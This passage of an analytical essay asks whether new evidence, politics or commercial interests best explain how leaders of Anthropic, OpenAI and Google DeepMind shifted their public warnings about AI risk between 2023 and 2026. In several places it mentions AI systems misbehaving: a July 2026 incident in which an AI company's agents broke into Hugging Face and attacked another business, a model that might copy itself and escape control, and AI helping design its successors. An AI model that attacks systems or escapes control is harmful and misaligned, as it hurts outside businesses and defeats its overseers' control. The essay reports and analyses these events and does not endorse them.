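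That September, Anthropic also found no sustained doubling of its own pace due to AI, which is hard to reconcile with "drastically faster" if that means several times faster. Amodei dated the change to "roughly this summer", so he had only about three months to judge by. In so short a time, a few impressive results close together could easily look like a new trend.

The leaders can partly reply by pointing to what they said. Amodei wrote that recursive self-improvement was "starting to happen", and his main fear was where it would lead, so his argument doesn't require the pace to have doubled already. A smaller increase could matter too. If capabilities research goes one and a half times as fast, safety researchers have eight months to do what they once had a year to do. Altman claimed less than Amodei, since a trajectory can steepen by any amount.

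This reply weakens the new-evidence explanation. An acceleration that is only beginning is still largely a forecast rather than new evidence, and Altman was already warning about recursive self-improvement in 2015. The Hugging Face incident is therefore the stronger of Amodei's two causes. OpenAI and METR both investigated it, and if Amodei is right about the models of 2023, it could not have happened then.

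## Do politics explain the changes better?

The evidence from 2026 may explain why Altman and Amodei asked for a slowdown that year. But evidence of AI's power can't explain why Altman asked the Senate for less regulation in May 2025 than in May 2023. AI models had become much more capable in between, so if that evidence had been his only guide, he should probably have asked for more.

According to the political explanation, AI company leaders talked about what their audience wanted to hear. In 2023, senators of both parties wanted to hear about danger, so the leaders talked about danger. By 2025, policymakers in Washington wanted growth and victory over China, so the leaders talked about those. In 2026, voters were turning against AI, which made it politically safer to talk about danger again. This explanation doesn't require anyone to have lied, since a chief executive can choose from many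 honest things to say about AI the ones his audience will like.

### Altman's two Senate hearings

Altman testified to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee on 16 May 2023, two weeks before he signed the extinction statement. The official transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), shows that the senators were very receptive. The Republican Josh Hawley wondered whether AI would turn out like the printing press or the atom bomb. The Democrat Richard Durbin could not recall another time when large companies had pleaded for regulation.

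Altman returned to Congress on 8 May 2025, this time before the Senate Commerce Committee. Goldman (2025) called the lawmakers "largely friendly and deferential" in *Sam Altman urges lawmakers against regulations that could 'slow down' U.S*. Ted Cruz, the Republican chairman, opened by saying that America "has to beat China". He attacked former president Joe Biden's executive order for casting AI as dangerous, and complained that many in the industry had "foolishly" supported such paternalism. The Senate Commerce Committee's *Winning the AI Race* (2025) contains his remarks and Altman's.

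| Subject | Altman in May 2023 | Altman in May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A new agency should license models above a capability threshold, and be able to take the licence away | A "heavy handed prior approval" process, in Cruz's words, would be "disastrous" |
| Safety standards | A model should have to pass specific tests before release | Government standards "can be helpful", but he didn't think they were needed |
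| Outside checks | Independent experts should audit models | Industry is working out the right standards, and government can adopt them later |
| What could go wrong | The technology "can go quite wrong"; a model might copy itself and escape | There will be "new risk areas", but the good will outweigh the bad "by orders of magnitude" |
| Other countries | America should lead, but the world needs common standards | American-led AI must prevail over an authoritarian version |

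This is a smaller reversal than the word "disastrous" suggests. Cruz had asked about a heavy-handed process like Europe's, and someone could oppose that and still want licences for a few extremely powerful models. Altman also told Senator Amy Klobuchar that he favoured risk-based regulation, and he said no when Senator Brian Schatz asked whether self-regulation was enough.

But his reason for licensing had become stronger. In 2023 he told Senator Mazie Hirono that the licences were for the approach to AGI, which he said might take a long time, rather than for the models of that day. Two years later, he said in his written statement to the Commerce Committee that OpenAI was confident of reaching AGI during President Donald Trump's term. By his own forecast, the systems he had wanted to license were now less than four years away, yet he was warning senators about approval processes.

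He gave Schatz a direct but very short explanation for the change. "As I have learned more about how the world works", he said, he had become more afraid that policy could go too far and have really bad consequences. He was more specific with Senator Eric Schmitt. He said OpenAI had an inside joke about announcing great new products that were "not available in the EU", because European users had to wait through a long process before a model's release. He also thought the American lead over China was not large, and that American influence depended on people around the world choosing American products.

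Those are real drawbacks, and he may well have understood them better after two years of selling ChatGPT around the world. But anyone who proposes a licence knows that getting one takes time. The delays in Europe are a good argument for a fast process, but a weaker argument against testing whether a model can copy itself and escape.

OpenAI's written answers after the 2025 hearing contain a small sign of politics. Schatz asked whether the company still maintained the voluntary commitments it had made under Biden. OpenAI replied that it "continues to prioritize" safe, secure and transparent development, but did not say that it maintained the commitments. When he asked the same question about similar commitments from a 2024 summit in Seoul, OpenAI said that it "remains committed" to fulfilling them. The simplest explanation is that the company didn't want to endorse anything associated with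 Biden while Trump was president.

Lima-Strong (2025), in *Transcript*, described the hearing as a notable shift in posture for Altman and some of the other industry leaders. Altman seemed eager to please. He said Cruz's opening had inspired him, put aside his script, and told a story about growing up with the American internet. When Senator Maria Cantwell asked whether the National Institute of Standards and Technology needed to set standards, the executives from Microsoft, AMD and CoreWeave all said yes, but Altman said he didn't think so. He may have been siding with Cruz, who had just mocked government guidance documents, or he may simply have believed what he said.

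Altman's 2023 testimony fits the political explanation less neatly than it first appears. He suggested licensing in his opening statement, before any senator had asked about it. He was also rather vague when asked about his fears. Senator Richard Blumenthal read out Altman's 2015 line about the greatest threat to humanity's existence, guessed that he might have meant jobs, and asked for his biggest nightmare. Altman talked about jobs. When another witness, the scientist Gary Marcus, pointed out that Altman still hadn't named his worst fear, Altman said it was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world", and he didn't mention extinction. If he had only been telling senators what they wanted to hear, he could have said much more about the danger.

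### Opposition to state laws began before Trump's return

California's Senate Bill 1047 would have required extra safety checks for AI models that cost more than $100 million to train, according to DailyAI's *Whistleblowers criticize OpenAI’s opposition to AI safety bill* (2024). OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to its author, state senator Scott Wiener, dated 21 August 2024. That was more than two months before the election that returned Trump to power, so OpenAI can't have been obeying the Trump White House.

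Digital Insurance's *OpenAI says California's controversial AI bill will hurt innovation* reported on a letter in which Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, argued that the bill would slow innovation and lead engineers and entrepreneurs to leave the state. He wanted a federal framework instead, which he said would help the country keep its advantage over China. Wiener replied that the letter did not criticize a single provision of his bill, according to Silicon Republic's *OpenAI says California AI safety bill will slow innovation* (2024). Governor Gavin Newsom later vetoed the bill.

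OpenAI's preference for federal rules was consistent with Altman's proposal to the Senate in 2023 for a national agency. That preference became harder to believe in May 2025, when Altman rejected prior approval even though Cruz had asked about America as a whole. The talk of China had begun by August 2024, so Altman didn't adopt it to please Cruz.

Anthropic reached a different conclusion about the same bill. Also on 21 August, after Wiener had amended it, Amodei wrote to Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs. The two companies faced the same governor, legislature and federal government, so the political climate alone can't explain why they disagreed.

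Anthropic and OpenAI differed again in 2025 over Senate Bill 53, California's milder transparency law. Anthropic endorsed it that September, before Newsom signed it. OpenAI asked Newsom to let companies comply with California's rules by meeting federal or European standards, which would have reduced the burden of a separate state system. This was much softer than its opposition to SB 1047.

OpenAI was less soft towards the bill's supporters. Platformer reports that the company had a sheriff deliver a subpoena to the home of a nonprofit advocate for SB 53, as part of an inquiry into whether Elon Musk was directing or influencing nonprofits. By April 2026 OpenAI was also backing an Illinois bill that would shield AI developers from liability for serious harm if they had not caused it recklessly or intentionally and had agreed to publish safety reports. In 2023 Altman had told Senator Lindsey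 Graham that there needed to be "clear responsibility by the companies".

Altman's tone and OpenAI's lobbying changed in roughly the same direction between 2023 and early 2026. The lobbying changed first, which suggests that the change in Washington mostly made it easier for Altman to say publicly what OpenAI had already begun to argue in Sacramento.

### The White House accuses Anthropic of fear-mongering

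Amodei's change is harder to explain by politics, because he and his colleagues became louder in 2025 while Washington was losing patience with warnings. In October 2025, for example, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark published the essay *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* in his newsletter, Import AI.

Clark compared people facing AI to a child who is afraid of shapes in a dark bedroom. When the child turns on the light, the shapes are usually clothes on a chair. With AI, he wrote, people turn on the light and find real creatures that nobody fully understands. He worried that AI systems had started to help design their successors, and that many people would rather believe they were dealing with an ordinary machine. He spoke up because he thought people could only learn to live with these systems if they first admitted what the systems were, and because he wanted the public to press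 the companies for more information before a crisis.

David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, responded on X that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture happens when an industry gains control over the rules meant to restrain it. He blamed the company for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

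Amodei answered a week later in a published statement that said Anthropic had praised much of Trump's AI plan, held a Defense Department agreement worth up to $200 million, and agreed with Vice President JD Vance that AI would bring both good and bad. He admitted to two disagreements. Anthropic had opposed a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws and had supported SB 53, although it would have preferred a federal standard. On startups, he pointed out that SB 53 exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue, and that startups were among Anthropic's most important customers.

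The exemption is a good answer to the charge that Anthropic wanted the law in order to crush small rivals, but it doesn't settle whether alarming language helps Anthropic in other ways. Under political pressure, Amodei changed his emphasis a great deal, writing warmly about an administration that had just attacked his company, but he kept his position on the law. Three months later he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, where he told humanity to wake up, so whatever effect Sacks had on him didn't last long.

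The political explanation could still work if Amodei was playing to a different audience, such as Democrats or state legislators, and he may have been. But if we choose each leader's audience after seeing what he said, the explanation will fit anything. Hassabis would need yet another audience, since he asked for international regulation in 2023, 2025 and 2026, under three quite different political moods.

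### Did the leaders follow public opinion or form it?

The Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked American adults how the increased use of AI in daily life makes them feel. They can answer that they are more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| When Pew asked | Adults surveyed | More concerned than excited | What the leaders were doing around then |
|---|---|---|---|
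| December 2022 | 11,004 | 38% | OpenAI had launched ChatGPT two weeks earlier |
| July–August 2023 | 11,201 | 52% | All three had signed the extinction statement in May |
| August 2024 | 5,410 | 51% | Altman was playing down AGI, and OpenAI opposed SB 1047 |
| June 2025 | 5,023 | 50% | Altman had warned against prior approval and published *The Gentle Singularity* |

Public concern rose by 14 points in about eight months and then barely changed for two years. So Altman wasn't following the public when he became calmer, and he didn't noticeably reassure it either. If politics made him calmer in 2024 and 2025, it must have been the politics of officials and legislators.

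The jump in 2023 doesn't prove that the leaders' warnings frightened people, because too much else happened in those eight months. Tens of millions of people tried ChatGPT, and the pause letter made headlines around the world. A Reuters/Ipsos poll of 4,415 American adults, completed on 15 May 2023, found that 61% thought AI posed risks to humanity. Most of the public was therefore worried before the two best-known warnings of that month, Altman's testimony the next day and the extinction statement two weeks later. However, Altman had been saying alarming things for years, and some of it had surely reached people.

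Pew's question is also imprecise for this purpose, because someone who worries about scams or job losses will give the same answer as someone who worries about extinction.

Casey Newton argued in Platformer that the public's dislike of AI was "co-created" by the people building it. That seems about right. In the large experiment described earlier, stories of future catastrophe raised concern, so leaders who spent a decade telling such stories probably had some effect. The leaders can't have been following public opinion at the start, because hardly any voters were thinking about superintelligence in 2015, when Altman wrote his blog posts.

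AI seems to have mattered more to voters by 2026. Newton cites a survey in which AI was rising in importance to voters faster than any other issue. He doesn't give its sample size or question wording, so it deserves less weight than the Pew series. But politicians can ignore a public worry until it affects how people vote. AI's rising importance to voters is therefore a plausible political cause of leaders' return to talking about danger in 2026, even though public concern had been high for three years.

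However, the political explanation doesn't fit the risks that leaders emphasized. In the message tests discussed earlier, warnings about extinction moved people less than warnings about jobs and children, so a leader who wanted to please voters would have begun with jobs and children. But in September, Amodei and Altman talked mostly about agents that escape control and AI that improves itself.

Sarah Shoker, who used to lead OpenAI's geopolitics team, thinks the companies wanted to change the subject. She told the Associated Press that they were talking about existential risk again while giving less priority to present dangers, such as AI systems that armies already use to kill people (ABC News, *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety*, 2026). She has a point about war and surveillance, which both leaders mostly left out of their case for slowing down. The same report lists uncontrolled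 hacking among the awkward subjects the companies were steering people away from. That is much less convincing, because both leaders made the Hugging Face break-in central to their argument, though it was embarrassing, particularly for Altman.

### When Trump said no

The clearest test of whether the leaders were simply deferring to the White House came in September 2026. Trump rejected the slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", as Alberto reports. He dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to ABC News. Sacks, by then co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, blamed the calls to slow down on a "Doomer Industrial Complex".

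The leaders kept arguing for the slowdown. If their words followed the president's wishes, they should have dropped the idea or at least gone quiet. Altman suggested that Trump could win the Nobel Peace Prize, which was flattering but still an argument for the slowdown. He then took his case for shared standards to the United Nations. In late November Amodei announced his waiting period, and Altman and Brockman proposed limits on superintelligence.

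They also had good reason to fear the president, since the June freeze on Anthropic's models had shown the industry what an angry or frightened White House could do. Alberto reports that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook", so they couldn't have been trying to please Beijing.

This is strong evidence against deference to the White House as an explanation for the September 2026 change. It is weaker evidence against that explanation for the May 2025 change, because a leader can defer to a government for a while and then stop. Altman may have judged in 2025 that opposing Washington would achieve nothing, and in 2026 that the risk had become serious enough to oppose it anyway. Politics and new evidence would then both be part of the explanation, at different times.

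A more cynical reading is that Trump's refusal made the leaders' position safer to take, because a company loses little by endorsing a slowdown that the government has promised not to impose. That may be partly right, and it's a reason to doubt how much the leaders were willing to give up, but it doesn't explain why they would annoy the president for no gain.

The administration was also less united than Trump's remarks suggest. Platformer noted reports in April 2026 that Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had questioned AI chiefs, including Amodei, about the security of their models before Anthropic released Mythos. Trump officials also reportedly urged Wall Street banks to test Mythos. So a leader who warned about cyberattacks that spring would have found some officials willing to listen, but this is little evidence that they would have welcomed a request for the whole industry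 to slow down.

The leaders may still have been speaking to other political audiences. ABC News suggested that the companies wanted to achieve political goals before the midterm elections in November. An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company had been calling for regulation for several years, which is true. The election can't be the whole reason, because both companies published their most detailed proposals on 30 November, almost four weeks after the vote. But the proposals came shortly before a new Congress. If the leaders expected it to write rules for AI, they had good reason to offer it a draft, and nothing that happened that autumn rules out this motive.

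### Pressure from their own employees

Staff are another audience the leaders can't easily ignore. A frontier company depends on a fairly small number of researchers whom rivals are always trying to hire, and some of these researchers joined because they were worried about catastrophe.

Former employees had put pressure on OpenAI before. DailyAI reported in August 2024 that two former researchers had written a letter criticizing its opposition to SB 1047 and its approach to safety. OpenAI didn't change its position on the bill. By 2026, more of the critics were people who still worked at the companies or had just left. Employees published an open letter in July, and Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and called for a pause.

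According to ABC News, the companies treated Coxon's post as an opportunity to highlight their own safety efforts. But Amodei proposed only a slower pace, so if he was responding to Coxon, he met only part of Coxon's request.

The timing makes it hard to attribute most of the change to employees. Coxon resigned too late to have influenced what Altman and Hassabis said in July. The open letter is a more plausible influence because it came out that month, but the Hugging Face break-in also happened in July, and employees and executives may both have been reacting to it.

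Pressure is also hard to separate from evidence when it comes from researchers. While a chief executive learns something about voters when they say they are afraid of AI, Amodei learns that someone who studies the problem for a living is very worried when Anthropic's own head of alignment science gives a high estimate of the risk. Amodei would have had both a political reason to listen to him, because losing such people would hurt the company, and a good scientific reason.

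## Do commercial interests explain the changes better?

Besides researchers, a frontier company has to keep customers, business partners and investors happy, and by 2026 it needed enormous amounts of their money. A critic can therefore argue that its leaders talked about catastrophic risk in whatever way was good for business.

Critics give conflicting accounts of how talking about catastrophic risk affects business. In one, companies benefit from sounding calm, because customers, partners and investors don't want to hear that a product may end in disaster. In the other, they benefit from warning that AI could threaten humanity, because the warning advertises how powerful AI is, helps a company build a reputation for safety, and may lead to rules that burden its rivals.

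Someone who assumes that sounding calm helps Altman's company and sounding alarmed helps Amodei's can explain anything either man says. To test these two accounts, we need to work out in advance what each predicts. If calm helps business, leaders should sound calmer when they are about to raise money or sign a big deal, and if alarm helps, they should sound more alarmed. On either account, companies with similar products and funding needs should sound roughly alike.

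### Did Altman play down AGI because of Microsoft?

When Altman said in December 2024 that AGI would "matter much less" than people thought, many analysts suspected that he wanted to end OpenAI's exclusive technology-sharing partnership with Microsoft. Beebom explains that under their contract, Microsoft would lose access to OpenAI's technology once OpenAI's board decided that the company had achieved AGI. The Wall Street Journal had reported that OpenAI executives saw this clause as leverage to end the deal or negotiate a better one.

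A board that declares AGI will face much easier questions if people see AGI as a modest milestone than if they think it is momentous and dangerous. A wish to make that declaration easier would also explain why Altman said AGI would come sooner than most people think, which he didn't need to say if he only wanted to soothe people. At the same event, he admitted that there was "not no tension" with Microsoft, although he thought the two companies' incentives were mostly aligned.

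Beebom suggests a second motive. Elon Musk was suing OpenAI and claimed that its control over AGI without adequate safeguards could lead to a catastrophe. The lawsuit gave Altman a reason to say AGI was harmless or far away, and the contract gave him a reason to say it was close. He said it was close and fairly harmless, which would have helped with both.

But Altman had already said much the same in Davos in January 2024, eleven months earlier. The contract also gave him no reason to add that the danger would come later, with superintelligence. And by April 2026 OpenAI depended less on Microsoft, because Amazon had announced a $50 billion investment in it, according to Axios' *OpenAI rips Anthropic, distances itself from Microsoft* (2026). If Altman had sounded calm mainly to pressure Microsoft, he would have had less reason to by then, yet that month he asked everyone to de-escalate. The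 contract may well have influenced how he talked about AGI in late 2024, but it explains little about his tone before or after.

### OpenAI's "positive message"

Two days after Altman's call for milder rhetoric, OpenAI's chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, sent staff a memo about strategy and Anthropic. She wrote that Anthropic's story was "built on fear", restriction, and the belief that only a few elites should control AI. Platformer also quotes her as predicting that OpenAI's "positive message will win over time."

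The memo is the best evidence that somebody senior at OpenAI believed a calm message helps sales. Dresser was writing to colleagues, so she had less need to be diplomatic than in a press release, and she clearly thought a company's message could help it beat a competitor. But it is a revenue chief's job to think that way. She didn't say that Altman had chosen the message for its effect on sales, and her complaint about elites matches what he was already saying in public about sharing the technology broadly.

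The revenue figures don't support Dresser's argument much. Anthropic had most recently reported annualized revenue of $30 billion, compared with OpenAI's $25 billion. Dresser claimed that Anthropic's figure was about $8 billion too high because Anthropic counts the share of sales it later pays to cloud partners, while OpenAI leaves out Microsoft's share. Accounting rules allow both methods, and Platformer could not confirm the $8 billion. Even if Dresser was right, Anthropic's annualized revenue was about $22 billion, so a much younger company with a story supposedly built on fear had nearly caught up with OpenAI.

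Altman suggested later that month that fear sells very well. Anthropic had restricted Mythos to a few organizations while warning about its hacking abilities. According to Shopifreaks' *Sam Altman accused Anthropic of fear-based marketing with Claude Mythos* (2026), Altman called this "clearly incredible marketing" and compared it to announcing a bomb and then offering people a bomb shelter for $100 million. Within two weeks, OpenAI's revenue chief had said that a positive message would win, and its chief executive had said that a frightening one was superb marketing. Both could be right if fear works for a while and optimism works in the end, but a commercial explanation that fits both messages can't be proved wrong.

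Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, thought Dresser was wrong about Anthropic. He asked OpenAI's leaders to stop caricaturing their rival, because it encouraged tribalism when the companies urgently needed to cooperate on safety. Fortune's *OpenAI revenue chief accuses rival Anthropic of goosing revenue projections* (2026) noted that both companies were moving toward stock market listings and would compete for many of the same investors.

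### What Anthropic could gain from its warnings

The best argument that Amodei's warnings help Anthropic comes from the journalist Kahn, who wrote that *The Adolescence of Technology* was "as much a novella-length marketing message" as a prophecy and a call to action. Anthropic had found that its focus on safety helped it sell to big companies, because many of the steps it took against catastrophic risks also made its models more reliable and easier to control. Kahn noticed how often Amodei mentioned the "constitution" Anthropic had developed for Claude, which sets the model apart from its competitors. He added that none of this made Amodei insincere.

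Kahn's argument explains why safe models sell, but not why frightening essays would help sell them. A bank that wants a reliable model doesn't need to read about AI systems that exterminate humanity, and Anthropic could advertise reliability calmly. The argument better explains why Amodei can sound alarmed without driving customers away, since his warnings fit a reputation they already like.

Quartz called the timing of Amodei's essay "marketing-grade" because Anthropic released an update to Claude on the same day. This is very weak evidence of a commercial motive, because AI companies release updates so often that few weeks pass without one.

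Amodei had already responded to this kind of criticism in November 2025, when Anthropic was worth $183 billion. He said that his concerns were genuine, that people could already verify some of them, and that others would depend on the future. "We're not always gonna be right", he admitted in CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*. This is a reasonable defence of his forecasts, but correct forecasts can also help sales.

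A better reply is that most large technology companies also wanted people to think their AI was powerful, and they didn't talk about extinction. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta said in 2016 that fears of an AI takeover were "more hysterical" than valid, and Amazon's Jeff Bezos called such fears overhyped in 2018. If talk of doom were good advertising, more executives would probably have tried it. A critic could answer that Meta and Amazon had other products to sell and no reputation for safety to protect. But that would limit the explanation to companies like Anthropic, and Altman's calm in 2025 would then need explaining.

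Alarm might also help a company by influencing regulation. In early 2024 the newsletter Disconnect argued that Altman's talk of an existential threat had distracted people from present harms and helped OpenAI influence the rules in the United States and Europe. By its account, he no longer needed to scare anyone once regulation was less of a threat and he had survived his firing. If this explanation is right, we should expect alarm when strict rules are likely and calm when they aren't.

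Commercial interests explain 2023 and early 2024 well. But the prediction that warnings of catastrophe rise with the threat of regulation failed in an important case. When California came close to imposing strict rules in August 2024, OpenAI responded with arguments about innovation and China, not catastrophe. In 2026 the threat of regulation and the warnings did return together, as predicted.

By late 2026, some people who care most about AI safety no longer believed in Anthropic's reputation for it. In *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026), former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler says many researchers he knows consider Anthropic the company most likely to get everyone killed. More than 100 people protested outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day its shares began trading.

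An Anthropic spokesperson replied that the company wanted to show that careful development can succeed commercially, and "to make safety something on which AI companies compete". Anthropic openly says that safety should be good for business, so we would expect to see evidence that it makes money from safety whether that strategy is working or is only an excuse.

### Warnings and the race to list

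Both companies prepared for an initial public offering (IPO), a company's first sale of shares to the public, while they were giving some of their starkest warnings. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic warn of AI risks while racing to IPO*, reported in June that both had published papers calling for a global slowdown, released new flagship models and filed for an IPO within the same fortnight. (Amodei's own June essay asked for mandatory tests, not a slowdown.)

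In September, the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, said the companies seemed to want public favour and the chance to set the terms of their own safety rules. It added that they could also position themselves as "cautious market leaders" when they needed new funding.

Investors disagreed about whether a warning would help sell shares. The venture capitalist Chamath Palihapitiya thought that if the companies' warnings were true, buyers would demand a much lower price, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Anthropic eyes IPO despite AI safety warnings*. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had invested in both companies, saw a "huge appetite" for their shares. Palihapitiya's view fits the idea that sounding calm helps a company sell shares. Gerstner had an interest in a successful sale, but even he said only that buyers could accept the risk, not that they would pay more because of it.

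Anthropic went public in November. It raised $81.3 billion by selling 980 million shares at $83 each, and the shares closed 17% higher on the first day, according to Direct Message News' *Anthropic's prospectus warns of "existential risks to humanity"* (2026).

| When | Money | What the leaders were saying | Source for the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Anthropic is worth $183 billion | Amodei worries about misuse and losing control of models | CBS News |
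| April 2026 | Latest reported annualized revenue is $30 billion at Anthropic and $25 billion at OpenAI | Altman asks people to "de-escalate the rhetoric" | Platformer |
| By mid-June 2026 | Both companies have filed for an IPO | Amodei asks for mandatory outside tests | Stan |
| September 2026 | Anthropic may seek a value of $2 trillion; OpenAI is in talks to raise money at $1.2 trillion or more | Both men back slower development | Hürriyet Daily News |
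| November 2026 | Anthropic raises $81.3 billion | Amodei announces a waiting period; Altman proposes limits on superintelligence | Direct Message News |

Anthropic was worth about $1.76 trillion on its first day of trading, which implies about $1.5 trillion at the offer price, roughly eight times its value a year earlier. A year of warnings hadn't stopped it from raising money, but nobody knows what investors would have paid without the warnings. By late November, the company's value had fallen closer to $1 trillion.

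Anthropic warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" in its IPO prospectus. Companies have to disclose known risks before they sell shares, so the warning isn't necessarily a sales pitch. John Coffee, a securities-law expert at Columbia Law School, explained in Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* that disclosure limits a company's liability for securities fraud if disaster strikes. Still, Anthropic wrote far more about risk than companies usually do. It used 93 of 335 pages, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, while SpaceX used 38.

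Anthropic warned in its prospectus that a serious safety incident at any frontier company could damage the whole industry's reputation and hurt Anthropic's business, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. In the same filing, the founders told investors that they had started Anthropic largely to help the world enjoy AI's benefits and avoid its dangers. They presented safety as a reason to buy the shares and danger as a reason to be careful, which supports Kahn's reading better than the idea that fear alone sells.

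Anthropic also had a strong commercial reason not to slow down. It reported $16.3 billion in revenue for the first half of 2026, or about $2.7 billion a month. It had agreed to pay SpaceX's AI business about $3.1 billion a month for computing power once all the capacity was available, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. Unless revenue kept growing, that contract alone would cost more than Anthropic took in.

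In Reuters' *Anthropic warns AI may pose 'existential risks to humanity' in IPO filing* (2026), Anthropic says that new models drive its customers' usage and therefore its revenue. Such a company would lose a lot from a real slowdown. A cynic could reply that Amodei must have expected either that the slowdown would not happen or that it would constrain his rivals just as much.

The National Memo's *No Brakes! Anthropic Speeding Toward IPO As The World Awaits AI Disaster* has a different cynical theory, that Amodei rushed to sell shares before an AI accident or doubts about the company's finances could destroy their value. That is a plausible reason to hurry, but someone who wants to sell before buyers get scared shouldn't publish, two months before the sale, a long essay about AI agents taking over the internet. The law may have required him to disclose the risk, but it didn't require him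 to publicize it so widely.

### Altman's "ill-advised moment"

Altman put off OpenAI's IPO and gave safety as the reason. "Right now would be an ill-advised moment to go public", he told Fortune on 11 September, "given everything happening with safety". Asked whether he meant 2027 instead, he said, "I would say not 2026" (Ma, 2026, *Sam Altman confirms OpenAI won't go public this year*).

The same article gives good reason to doubt that safety was the original motive. The New York Times had reported in June, before the Hugging Face break-in, that OpenAI was leaning towards going public in 2027. A major consideration then was SpaceX's IPO, after which SpaceX shares jumped and then quickly fell. War and inflation had also unsettled markets. Hindustan Times called Altman's remark a "cheeky dig" at Anthropic, which was about to sell its own shares.

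OpenAI may have already been leaning against a 2026 IPO for other reasons, with safety concerns strengthening that decision. Bloomberg's *OpenAI’s Altman Says No IPO in 2026, Firm to Prioritize Safety* notes that OpenAI had filed confidentially in June but had never set a date, so Altman wasn't cancelling a firm plan. The company could still raise money privately in the meantime.

Altman's chief financial officer, Sarah Friar, told CNBC three days after the interview appeared that releasing advanced models more slowly would not undermine OpenAI's revenue growth. "Even if we stop today," she said, the world would have a massive amount of intelligence available. If she was right, Altman could endorse a slower pace without giving up much revenue. But she was also reassuring investors, and Anthropic told its own investors, in a document with legal consequences, that its revenue came from new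 models.

### How share prices reacted

Amodei published his essay on pacing on a Saturday, and markets reacted on Monday 14 September. Nvidia, which makes the chips most AI companies use, closed 3.3% lower, and its rival Advanced Micro Devices fell 4%, as The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) reports. In Tokyo, SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI, fell 10.7%, according to ETV Bharat's *AI Stocks Drop On Calls For A Global Slowdown* (2026). The American market as a whole barely moved, with the S&P 500 index of large companies down 0.48%, according to Xinhua's *U.S. stocks sink amid AI slowdown warnings* (2026).

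Shares of Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, which all spend heavily on AI, rose that morning, with Alphabet up almost 2% (Roytburg, *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, 2026). The analyst Gil Luria explained that if progress slowed, such companies could stop building data centres and collect the returns from those they already had, while their chip suppliers would lose orders. Shares of software companies, which investors had feared AI would replace, also rose (Reuters, *Nasdaq drags on Wall St as AI slowdown fears hammer Nvidia, chipmakers*, 2026).

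One day's market moves are weak evidence of the essay's effect, because oil prices had jumped, inflation was accelerating, and traders expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates that week. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had listed shares, so no share price directly measures how the essay affected them. SoftBank's share price is the closest substitute, but its investors had also just learned that OpenAI's IPO would be delayed.

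The fall in chipmakers' shares still suggests that investors paid more attention to the possible slowdown than to the boast about AI's power. If a warning mainly advertised that power, investors should have expected more demand for chips, and the shares should have risen. Investors may not have been very convinced that a slowdown was coming, though. Luria himself said the companies were "not actually slowing down" until they announced a halt to training.

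Nvidia's apparent interest in investing in Anthropic is harder to reconcile with the idea that Amodei's alarm was bad for the company. Nvidia was one of the companies that lost most from his essay, but on the day its shares fell, reports said it was discussing an investment of up to $10 billion in Anthropic, according to International Business Times' *Nvidia Shares Slide 3.15% as Industry Calls to Slow AI Development*.

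The analyst Dan Ives pointed out that if OpenAI and Anthropic slowed down, Meta and other developers could use the time to catch up. So a company in the lead has a commercial reason to want everyone to slow down at once, which is what Amodei proposed. But we can't tell from the proposal whether he was motivated by commercial interest or sincere worry, because a sincerely worried leader would ask for the same thing. The danger wouldn't shrink much if less careful companies took the lead.

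### Different in 2025, alike in September 2026

In 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic were both raising money, selling AI models and competing for the same researchers. Altman warned senators about heavy-handed approval in May and published *The Gentle Singularity* in June. In July, Amodei said he had decided to speak more forcefully. If the same tone would have helped both businesses, one of the two men chose the wrong one.

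A defender of the commercial explanation can answer that OpenAI and Anthropic had different customers. Hundreds of millions of people used ChatGPT, and many of them presumably wanted a friendly assistant, while Anthropic was winning over big companies that cared about control. This version of the explanation is better because it predicts that a company will talk more about danger as it sells more to businesses.

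Dresser's memo is a good test of that prediction, and the prediction fails. In the memo, she celebrated OpenAI's move towards business customers and their demand through Amazon, but she also promised that a positive message would win. OpenAI was pursuing the same kind of customer as Anthropic and still did not want to sound like Anthropic.

By September 2026, Altman and Amodei were both calling for a slower pace, but their companies' commercial positions had diverged. Anthropic was weeks away from filing publicly for a very large share sale, and OpenAI had just postponed its own. If listing plans determined how leaders talk, the two should have sounded different at that point.

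That explanation also fits Hassabis poorly. He had no IPO to promote, because Alphabet was already a listed company with large profits from other businesses. Yet he too had grown louder about catastrophic risk that year, and he backed the proposal. Musk also endorsed it, and SpaceX's shares fell. Amodei's supporters stood to gain and lose quite different amounts of money.

The Hugging Face break-in that summer and the publicity that followed did affect all the leaders, which suggests a more modest commercial explanation. Once an AI company's agents had attacked another business, customers and investors were going to ask whether the company could control its models, and a cheerful answer would have been much less likely to convince them than in 2025. On this account, commercial interests did push the leaders towards alarm in September, but only because of the event that Altman and Amodei gave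 as their reason.

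## Can a leader's stated reasons be checked against what his company did?

Amodei and Altman could both be sincere when they say the Hugging Face break-in changed their minds and still be wrong, because people are often bad at knowing why they did something.

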